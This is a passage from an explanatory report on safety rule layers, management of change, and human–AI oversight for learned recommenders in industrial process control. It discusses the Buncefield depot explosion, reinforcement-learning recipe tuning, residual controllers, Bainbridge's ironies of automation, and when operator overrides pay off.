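The share of justified blocks is a poor measure of the rules because it also depends on the recommender. If only 0.01% of a better model's proposals are hazardous, the share falls to about 1%, even though the rules are as good as before. If retraining raises that figure to 1%, half the blocks are justified and the layer looks much more useful, but about ten hazards a year now get through.

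Engineers therefore need to measure the two kinds of error separately. Parallel running works well for measuring false blocks. A month of it yields 8,640 proposals and, at these rates, about 86 false blocks, though these may have only a few causes, since one badly placed limit can reject the same proposal all day. But the same month contains only about nine hazardous proposals. To show with 95% confidence that the layer catches at least 99% of hazardous proposals, engineers would need to see it catch 299 without a miss, which would take nearly three years of parallel running.

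Another advantage of testing the layer by itself is speed. A test program can send it 299 hazardous proposals in minutes, without waiting for the model to make a mistake. But the proposals must resemble mistakes the recommender would really make. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a long run of successes can have explanations other than good reliability. A tester who tries 299 setpoints above 75 °C has tested one comparison 299 times and learned nothing about how the layer handles slow drift or a faulty sensor.

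### Keeping the layer valid

A rule layer that passed every test can become wrong when the plant, the limits or the model changes. Management of change is the procedure for reviewing the consequences of a change before making it. For example, if a 200 kW heater replaces the tank's 250 kW heater, the limit on heat demand has to fall to 200 kW. The stored safe value of 65 °C also needs review, because the new heater can hold that temperature only up to a flow of about 1.1 kilograms per second instead of 1.3. After the model is retrained, proofs about simple rules still hold, but engineers have to remeasure block rates and the number of hazardous proposals.

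At the Buncefield fuel depot, where no learned model was involved, the final protective layer did not work. That layer was an independent switch fitted to Tank 912 in July 2004. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the site's safety report required a management of change exercise when replacing critical equipment, but nobody carried one out. Such a review would typically have covered changes to testing procedures and might have revealed that the new switch needed a padlock.

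#### Tests that disable the protection

The way staff tested the switch made the problem worse. Raising the test lever set off the alarm circuit as if petrol had reached the switch. Without a padlock to hold it, the lever could then drop and leave the tank unprotected, even though the test had succeeded. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

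A rule layer can fail if a technician leaves it in test mode or forgets to restore a limit. Every test should therefore end with a forbidden proposal, sent by the normal route, to confirm that the layer rejects it. For the tank, proposing 75.5 °C is better than proposing 90 °C because it will do no harm if the layer is off.

#### Temporary bypasses

Staff at Buncefield knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the tank stayed in use for about three months without a replacement switch. Another busy petrol tank had run without a working switch for at least nine months.

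A bypass can cancel much of a layer's protection. If a rule layer normally misses 1 hazard in 10 and is off for three months of the year, the average chance of a miss is

$$0.25+0.75\times 0.1=0.325$$

if hazards are equally likely at any time. The risk reduction factor falls from 10 to about 3. A plant can limit this by giving each bypass an owner and an expiry time, and by keeping the recommender disconnected until the rules are back.

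The depot's gauging system also let all control-room staff change any parameter, including the alarm settings. The investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident, but a rule layer that all staff could edit would offer little protection against a well-meant change made during a busy shift.

#### Sensor drift

Rules can't compensate for a sensor that slowly becomes inaccurate, so plants recalibrate sensors regularly and compare them with other instruments. The tank's fouled sensor, which read 75 °C when the water was at 85 °C, would pass any range check. But heating 0.9 kilograms of water per second from 20 to 75 °C takes about 208 kW, and the heater was using 246 kW. The 38 kW difference would reveal the fault. If the flow and power meters together are uncertain by 5%, or about 10 kW, this check won't detect a sensor error smaller than about 3 °C.

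A similar comparison might have helped at Buncefield, where the gauge showed a constant level while petrol kept flowing in, and no one was warned of the mismatch. The COMAH Competent Authority writes that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level didn't match the filling data. But the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that such a function was already installed that night and had not been set up correctly for Tank 912.

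#### Watching the block rate

The gauge had stuck 14 times in the 102 days before the explosion, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor. The defects log did not show how often this happened, so the operations manager didn't know. The depot's auditors had checked that safety systems were in place, but not whether they worked or people used them.

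A plant can avoid some of this by automatically counting the blocks for each rule and having someone review the counts. At the rates in the table, the layer would block about 22 proposals a week. A sudden rise might come from a failing sensor, a changed model or a limit that no longer fits the equipment. A week with no blocks also needs investigation, because the recommender might have improved or someone might have switched the layer off. A single day without a block means little, because at an average of about three blocks a day, it would happen by chance roughly 15 times a year if blocks occur independently.

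## Combining engineers' and operators' knowledge with learned models

A rule layer applies engineers' knowledge after the recommender has made a proposal. Engineers can also apply their knowledge earlier, by limiting the options the model can choose from, and operators can add their own while the plant runs. Both affect how many bad proposals reach the rule layer, but it is still needed.

### Learning the numbers in an existing recipe

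Many plants make chemicals in batches by following a recipe, a fixed sequence of steps with numerical settings. A recipe for a simple tank might be to start the pump at a given rate, wait until the level reaches a given height, stop the pump for a given time and then open the outlet. Experts write the sequence and usually also choose the settings, using experience and trial and error.

Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, kept the experts' sequence of steps and used reinforcement learning to set the numbers. They tested this on a simulated reactor that turns a monomer, an ingredient fed in gradually, into a polymer. The recipe has three phases and 14 numbers, including how fast to increase the feed, the reactor's temperature setpoint, the tuning of the temperature controller and the condition for moving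 to the next phase. At the start of each phase, the program reads the state of the reactor and sets that phase's numbers one at a time. Conventional controllers then run the phase to its end, and the program receives a score for the whole phase.

This leaves much less to learn, because the whole batch requires only 14 decisions. A program that sets the flows and temperatures itself every 30 seconds makes 240 decisions in two hours.

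Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 versions of a program that controlled the reactor directly. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches within the five hours allowed for each, and only two of those broke limits in fewer than 5% of recorded states. The better one still broke limits in 1.54% of states, or about six states per batch, and took longer than the recipe with fixed numbers. The learned recipes broke no limits in the 50 batches and finished more than an hour sooner on average than the fixed recipe. Predictive control with an exact model of the reactor was even faster, but plants rarely have such a model.

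The extra hour is hard to interpret because the fixed recipe used reasonable constants rather than the best ones. Some of the gain may come from better constants, which a plant could use without a program that adapts them to each batch. Fifty batches without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to about 6% per batch, at 95% confidence. All of these results come from simulation.

If the program crashes during a phase, the controllers carry on with the numbers they have and the phase ends at its usual condition. The plant then needs stored default numbers for the next phase. Badly chosen numbers are harder to contain than a crash. Brandner and Lucia argue that the recipe should be safe as long as the numbers stay in a range that experts have certified, but that holds only if the experts also certified the combinations. A steep feed ramp and a slow temperature controller might each be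 acceptable alone, yet together let unreacted monomer build up faster than the cooling can handle. The simulation limits the temperature the mixture would reach if this monomer reacted without cooling. During training, however, exceeding this limit only lowers the program's score, so plant engineers would still want a written check on that temperature.

Reviewing the program's choices is at least practical, because an operator would see five numbers before the first phase, six before the second and three before the third, in terms that site staff already use.

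### Using learning to find two constants

A plant can also use a learned model during design but not in daily operation. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) did this on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation of common difficulties in industrial control, such as delayed effects and conflicting goals. All six researchers work for Liveline Technologies, which sells AI for manufacturing.

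The simulation has three controls, each with a range from −1 to 1. "Velocity" drives the output, "gain" affects energy use and "shift" affects wear. The task was to move the output y from 50 to 70 and hold it there. At each of 200 steps the score was

$$R=-\left[\left(\frac{70-y}{10}\right)^2+0.005\,C+0.005\,F\right]$$

where C is energy consumption and F is wear. An ordinary controller can handle velocity, but it has no way to choose the other two.

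Gu and colleagues trained 50 copies of each of three learning algorithms. The best algorithm, TD3, either solved the task or failed badly, depending on its random starting point. One failed copy drove the output to 100. The successful copies held gain at −1 and shift at +1, so the engineers fixed those two values, used a conventional controller to set velocity, and retuned it. This combination had a total score of −203.46, practically the same as the best learned policy's −204.92. With gain and shift left at zero, the conventional controller scored −291.56.

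The improvement is real, but reinforcement learning took more simulation than necessary to find it. Both constants are at the ends of their ranges, so a simple search could try −1, 0 and 1 for each. Testing the nine combinations with 100 controller tunings each would take 180,000 simulated steps, while training the 50 copies of TD3 took 1.75 million. Reinforcement learning would be easier to justify for a dozen constants whose best values lay somewhere in the middle. When a best value is at the end of a range, it is also worth asking why the range stops there, as with the heated tank's outdated minimum of 60 °C.

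This is the most conservative of the designs for safety, because no learned part runs in the plant. Engineers have two numbers to review, and the controller keeps its familiar behaviour. But when the equipment ages or the target changes, the numbers stay the same until someone repeats the search.

### Adding a learned correction to a conventional controller

In a third design, the learned model runs all the time but only adds to what a conventional controller does:

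$$u=u_{\text{PID}}+u_{\text{learned}}$$

Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant that Alhazmi later used for language models. The controller moved one valve to hold the flow of a feed when part of the supply failed. The learned part began by imitating the PID controller and then explored from there. Its training covered a disturbance of 65%, and the test added one of 70%, close to the point at which the plant shuts itself down. Scores are averages over ten runs, and closer to zero is better:

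| Controller | 65% disturbance | 70% disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| PID | −17.71 | −23.54 |
| Learned controller alone | −2.58 | −12.25 |
| PID plus learned correction | −1.85 | −6.25 |

At 65%, the learned controller did almost all of the control, and the PID controller's contribution fell to zero. At 70%, the learned controller couldn't restore the normal flow alone, and in the combined version the PID controller supplied the missing correction. This is evidence that the PID controller can help in conditions outside the training data. However, the scores exclude the initial period in which the two controllers settled down together, which a real plant would have to go through.

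The results were worse when the learned part received all 41 of the plant's measurements instead of one. Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher then added a detector that infers from the measurements whether the plant is in an abnormal state, and let the correction act only in that state. PID control alone scored −14,942, and the six versions with a correction scored as follows:

| Preparation of the learned part | Always active | Active only in abnormal states |
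|---|---|---|
| None | −21,845 | −14,342 |
| Imitated the PID controller first | −21,745 | −14,340 |
| Imitated it first and throughout training | −17,188 | −14,274 |

All three versions that were always active did worse than the controller they were meant to improve, while the best version overall beat it by about 4.5%. Keeping the learned part inactive in normal conditions mattered far more than how the engineers had trained it. This fits the results from Rosenthal's column, where a language model did harm when nothing needed fixing.

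If the learned part stops and its output goes to zero, the PID controller keeps running and the plant operates as it did before the learned part was added. The PID controller can compensate for an output stuck at a wrong value only within limits. Suppose a learned correction on the heated tank sticks at +30 kW. The tank needs 210 kW to hold 70 °C, so the PID controller's integral term gradually lowers its own share to 180 kW and the water returns to its setpoint. If the correction sticks at +250 kW, the PID controller can only reduce its share to zero, so the heater stays at full power and the water heats to almost 80 °C.

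A cap on the correction prevents this. At the tank's normal settings, the heater has 40 kW to spare above the 210 kW it needs, so the PID controller can cancel any steady error of up to 40 kW in either direction. The cap is a written rule too, and engineers would have to recalculate it for other flows. It also doesn't stop the correction from swinging back and forth faster than the PID controller can respond.

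### Bainbridge's argument about the operator

All three designs rely on a person to step in when the automatic parts cannot handle a situation. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that automation makes it harder for people to step in.

The argument starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The designer's own errors then cause problems, and operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

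Taking over manual control requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has watched a screen for years may have lost it. Operators also tend to be needed only when something is wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades in the same way, and an operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to the controls by an alarm doesn't get that time and has to act on very little information.

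Monitoring an automated process is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than an operator, the operator has no good basis for judging which of the computer's decisions to accept.

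Bainbridge concluded that plants with the most reliable automation, which need operators to step in least often, may have to spend the most on training them. In 1983, many automated plants still had staff who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Yokkaichi is in a similar position now because its operators adjusted the column's valves by hand until 2022.

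Bainbridge's argument applies where a shutdown is expensive and there are some minutes to think, as is often the case with a distillation column or a cooling plant. Bainbridge accepts that a plant should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap, and that a failure that develops in seconds needs an automatic response whatever it costs. The paper draws on studies of pilots, operators and laboratory volunteers, and does not measure how fast skill declines in a working plant. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, later used case studies from three fields to trace where the ironies persist.

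It suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too risky. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies for diagnosing faults. It also suggests that automatic systems fail in an obvious way and monitor for unusual movements that their own corrections would hide. A recommender with a fallback controller can be set up to do both. Companies say little about practice, possibly because it takes up production time.

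### A recommender in a simulated control room

If people are poor at taking over unaided, a recommender might help them when an alarm sounds. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, with 48 volunteers on a simulated formaldehyde plant that has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. Most were students, typically taking a master's degree in chemical engineering. All had written procedures on screen, and 25 also had a box with recommendations.

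The recommendations came from two models. Engineers built one from the physical equations of the process and their own judgement about possible faults. It detects a fault by comparing how likely the readings are separately and together:

$$\text{conf}=\log\frac{P(e_1)\,P(e_2)\cdots P(e_n)}{P(e_1,e_2,\dots,e_n)}$$

Suppose the nitrogen valve is in automatic mode 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time, but they occur together only 0.1% of the time. The product of the separate probabilities is 4.75%, far more than 0.1%, so the result is positive and the model searches for a fault that would explain the combination. It then predicts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and picks the action with the lowest expected cost.

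The engineers' model recommends ranges, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour in one scenario. A program trained by reinforcement learning then suggests an exact value, in this case 5.6. The screen shows the operator that value only if it is inside the range, and otherwise shows the range alone. With this small rule layer, the operator still has usable advice from the engineers' model if the learned program fails.

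The volunteers handled three faults. The table gives average times, apparently in seconds, until they first took manual control and until they made the right adjustment. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference:

| Fault | Took control, without / with recommendations | Made the adjustment, without / with recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control fails | 276 / 107* | 339 / 259 |
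| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 / 63* | 361 / 155* |
| Cooling control fails | 190 / 117 | 788 / 680 |

In the third and hardest fault, the standard remedy did not work, and the volunteer had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague repaired the equipment on site. The recommendations made no significant difference here, although the averages differed in the same direction as for the other faults. The recommendations helped most when the written procedure contained the right response and the volunteer only had to find it.

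During each scenario, the experimenters asked volunteers what the plant was doing and what it would do next. Volunteers with recommendations scored significantly lower on this test of situation awareness, although a questionnaire afterwards showed no difference. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that these volunteers relied on the recommendations, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but understood the situation better. The researchers suggest using the recommendations under time pressure and the procedures when there is time.

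The effect on workload is less clear than the paper's summary implies. On a standard questionnaire, overall workload was about the same in both groups, and only frustration was lower with recommendations. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (2025), a later analysis of 41 participants, reports that those with recommendations had smaller pupils (about 3.3 against 3.6 millimetres), which usually indicates less mental effort. Heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. Less effort could mean that the task had become easier or that people were thinking less about it.

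Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed the same experiment and partly disagree. They found that the group with recommendations acted faster and more accurately and had fewer alarms, but that both groups brought the plant back to safety about equally often. The paper's summary says the recommendations improved situation awareness, but its results show the opposite. The group without recommendations did better on the paper's measure of overall performance but worse on the one used by Mietkiewicz and colleagues. Both analyses indicate that the recommendations saved time and lowered situation awareness, but neither shows that they made the plant safer.

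People also used the recommendations in very different ways. Eye-tracking showed that some looked only at the recommendation box, some only at the procedures, and some checked one against the other, so an average over the group is a poor guide to any one operator.

The experiment treated the recommended values as correct, so it doesn't show how many volunteers would have noticed a bad one. That is the most important question for advisory mode. There is reason to expect that many would not have noticed, because their awareness was already lower.

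An earlier experiment on a nuclear plant's procedures had a clearer result. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, with a support system, 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors, decided 25% faster and reported less mental workload. But Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that the experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it could have missed the same side effect.

Abbas and colleagues propose going further, with a model that predicts from operators' actions whether they are about to fail and then offers to take over. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) study how well behavioural data can predict correct responses to alarms. Bainbridge pointed out long ago that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling at any moment. If a hidden prediction triggers a change of control, the operator and the computer could each leave the problem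 to the other.

### When people and AI do worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments outside industry that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

The average combines results that differed by type of task. According to MIT Sloan, where two of the three researchers teach, combinations of people and AI did best in tasks where people outperformed the AI and in tasks that involve creating content. They tended to do worse where the AI was better alone, because people with the final say overruled it at the wrong times. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time and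 human supervision made the result worse.

In a plant, this would mean leaving routine energy savings to a recommender that has proved better at them, and asking people only about conditions they understand better. This calls for caution, however, because most of the tasks in the experiments had little in common with running a plant. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they used much weaker AI than plants can buy today, and stronger AI could make human overrides even less useful on average. The comparison is also demanding, since a combination can be worse than the AI alone and still better than the person alone. In a new plant, nobody may yet know whether the person or the AI is better.

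Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for rare dangers. An operator who slightly reduces the savings every day but prevents one fire in ten years is well worth having, even though they lower the average score.

### When an override helps

Critics of overrides argue that a company which lets operators reject recommendations whenever they like will lose the gain it paid for. A simple calculation shows when they are right. Suppose that each good recommendation saves one unit, that a share p of the recommendations are bad, and that each bad one costs c units. The operator rejects a share h of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones, and a rejection leaves the old setting in place. Overrides then pay only if

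$$p\,h\,c>(1-p)\,f$$

Take 100 recommendations, of which two are bad and cost ten units each. An operator who catches one of the two gives these results:

| Share of good recommendations rejected | Net saving (units) |
|---|---|
| No overrides at all | 78 |
| 5% | 83 |
| 10% | 78 |
| 30% | 59 |

Overrides increase the saving when the operator rejects 5% of good recommendations, but cut it by a quarter when the operator rejects 30%. An operator who can't tell good recommendations from bad rejects both at the same rate (h = f). Overrides then help only if the recommendations do more harm than good overall, in which case the plant should switch the recommender off.

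The balance changes when a bad recommendation could wreck equipment. If c is 1,000 instead of 10, even the operator who rejects 30% of good recommendations halves the damage. But the plant would still lose far more than it saved, so it would need written rules that catch far more than half of the bad recommendations. Frequent overrides therefore look worst in plants where good rules already prevent the expensive mistakes, because overrides there mainly affect the savings.

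Both h and f depend on the circumstances in which people decide. An override is most likely to help when the operator knows something that isn't in the model's inputs. Staff at the Chinese coal plants, for instance, knew the properties of the coal and could know that a bearing was running warm. An operator who disagrees with the model but has only the same readings lacks this advantage, and the model was trained on far more examples than the operator has seen.

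Operators also need to find out whether their overrides were right. Bainbridge notes that people controlling a process by hand often correct their errors within seconds, because they see the effect, but repeat errors when they set up automatic equipment that gives them no feedback. Operators usually get no such feedback on overrides. If an operator rejects 72 °C for the tank and keeps 70 °C, nobody sees what would have happened at 72 °C. A plant could estimate it by running both settings through a simulator at the end of the shift. For harmless disagreements, it could apply a random half of the rejected recommendations and compare the results, provided the operators agree and can still veto anything they think is dangerous.

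How much time operators have also matters. Bainbridge quotes a study by Sinaiko in which people left most decisions to the computer when work was light but overrode it much more often when work was heavy and they had the least time to think. In another study Bainbridge reports, by Ephrath, performance was worse with the computer's help because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added work. Both studies are more than 40 years old, but a recommender that requires approval every five minutes during an alarm flood would create the same conditions.

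Operators sometimes override a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with the recommendation itself. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. The operators were probably bored and wanted to keep a skill that gave them standing. A company would be wrong to count such switches as evidence against its recommender. Scheduling periods of manual control for times when the plant can tolerate it could meet the same need and keep the operators in practice.

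An operator's replacement value can also be wrong. If the recommender proposes 72 °C and the operator types 79 °C, the equipment downstream is in the same danger as if the model had proposed 79 °C. Bainbridge recommends checking the effects of people's actions without assuming that they follow a particular method. A limit of 75 °C applies however the value was chosen, so the plant can send overrides through the same rule layer as recommendations. In an emergency, the right action may be outside the normal limits, so operators need a separate, clearly marked way to bypass the rules, with the interlocks and the safety instrumented system still in place.
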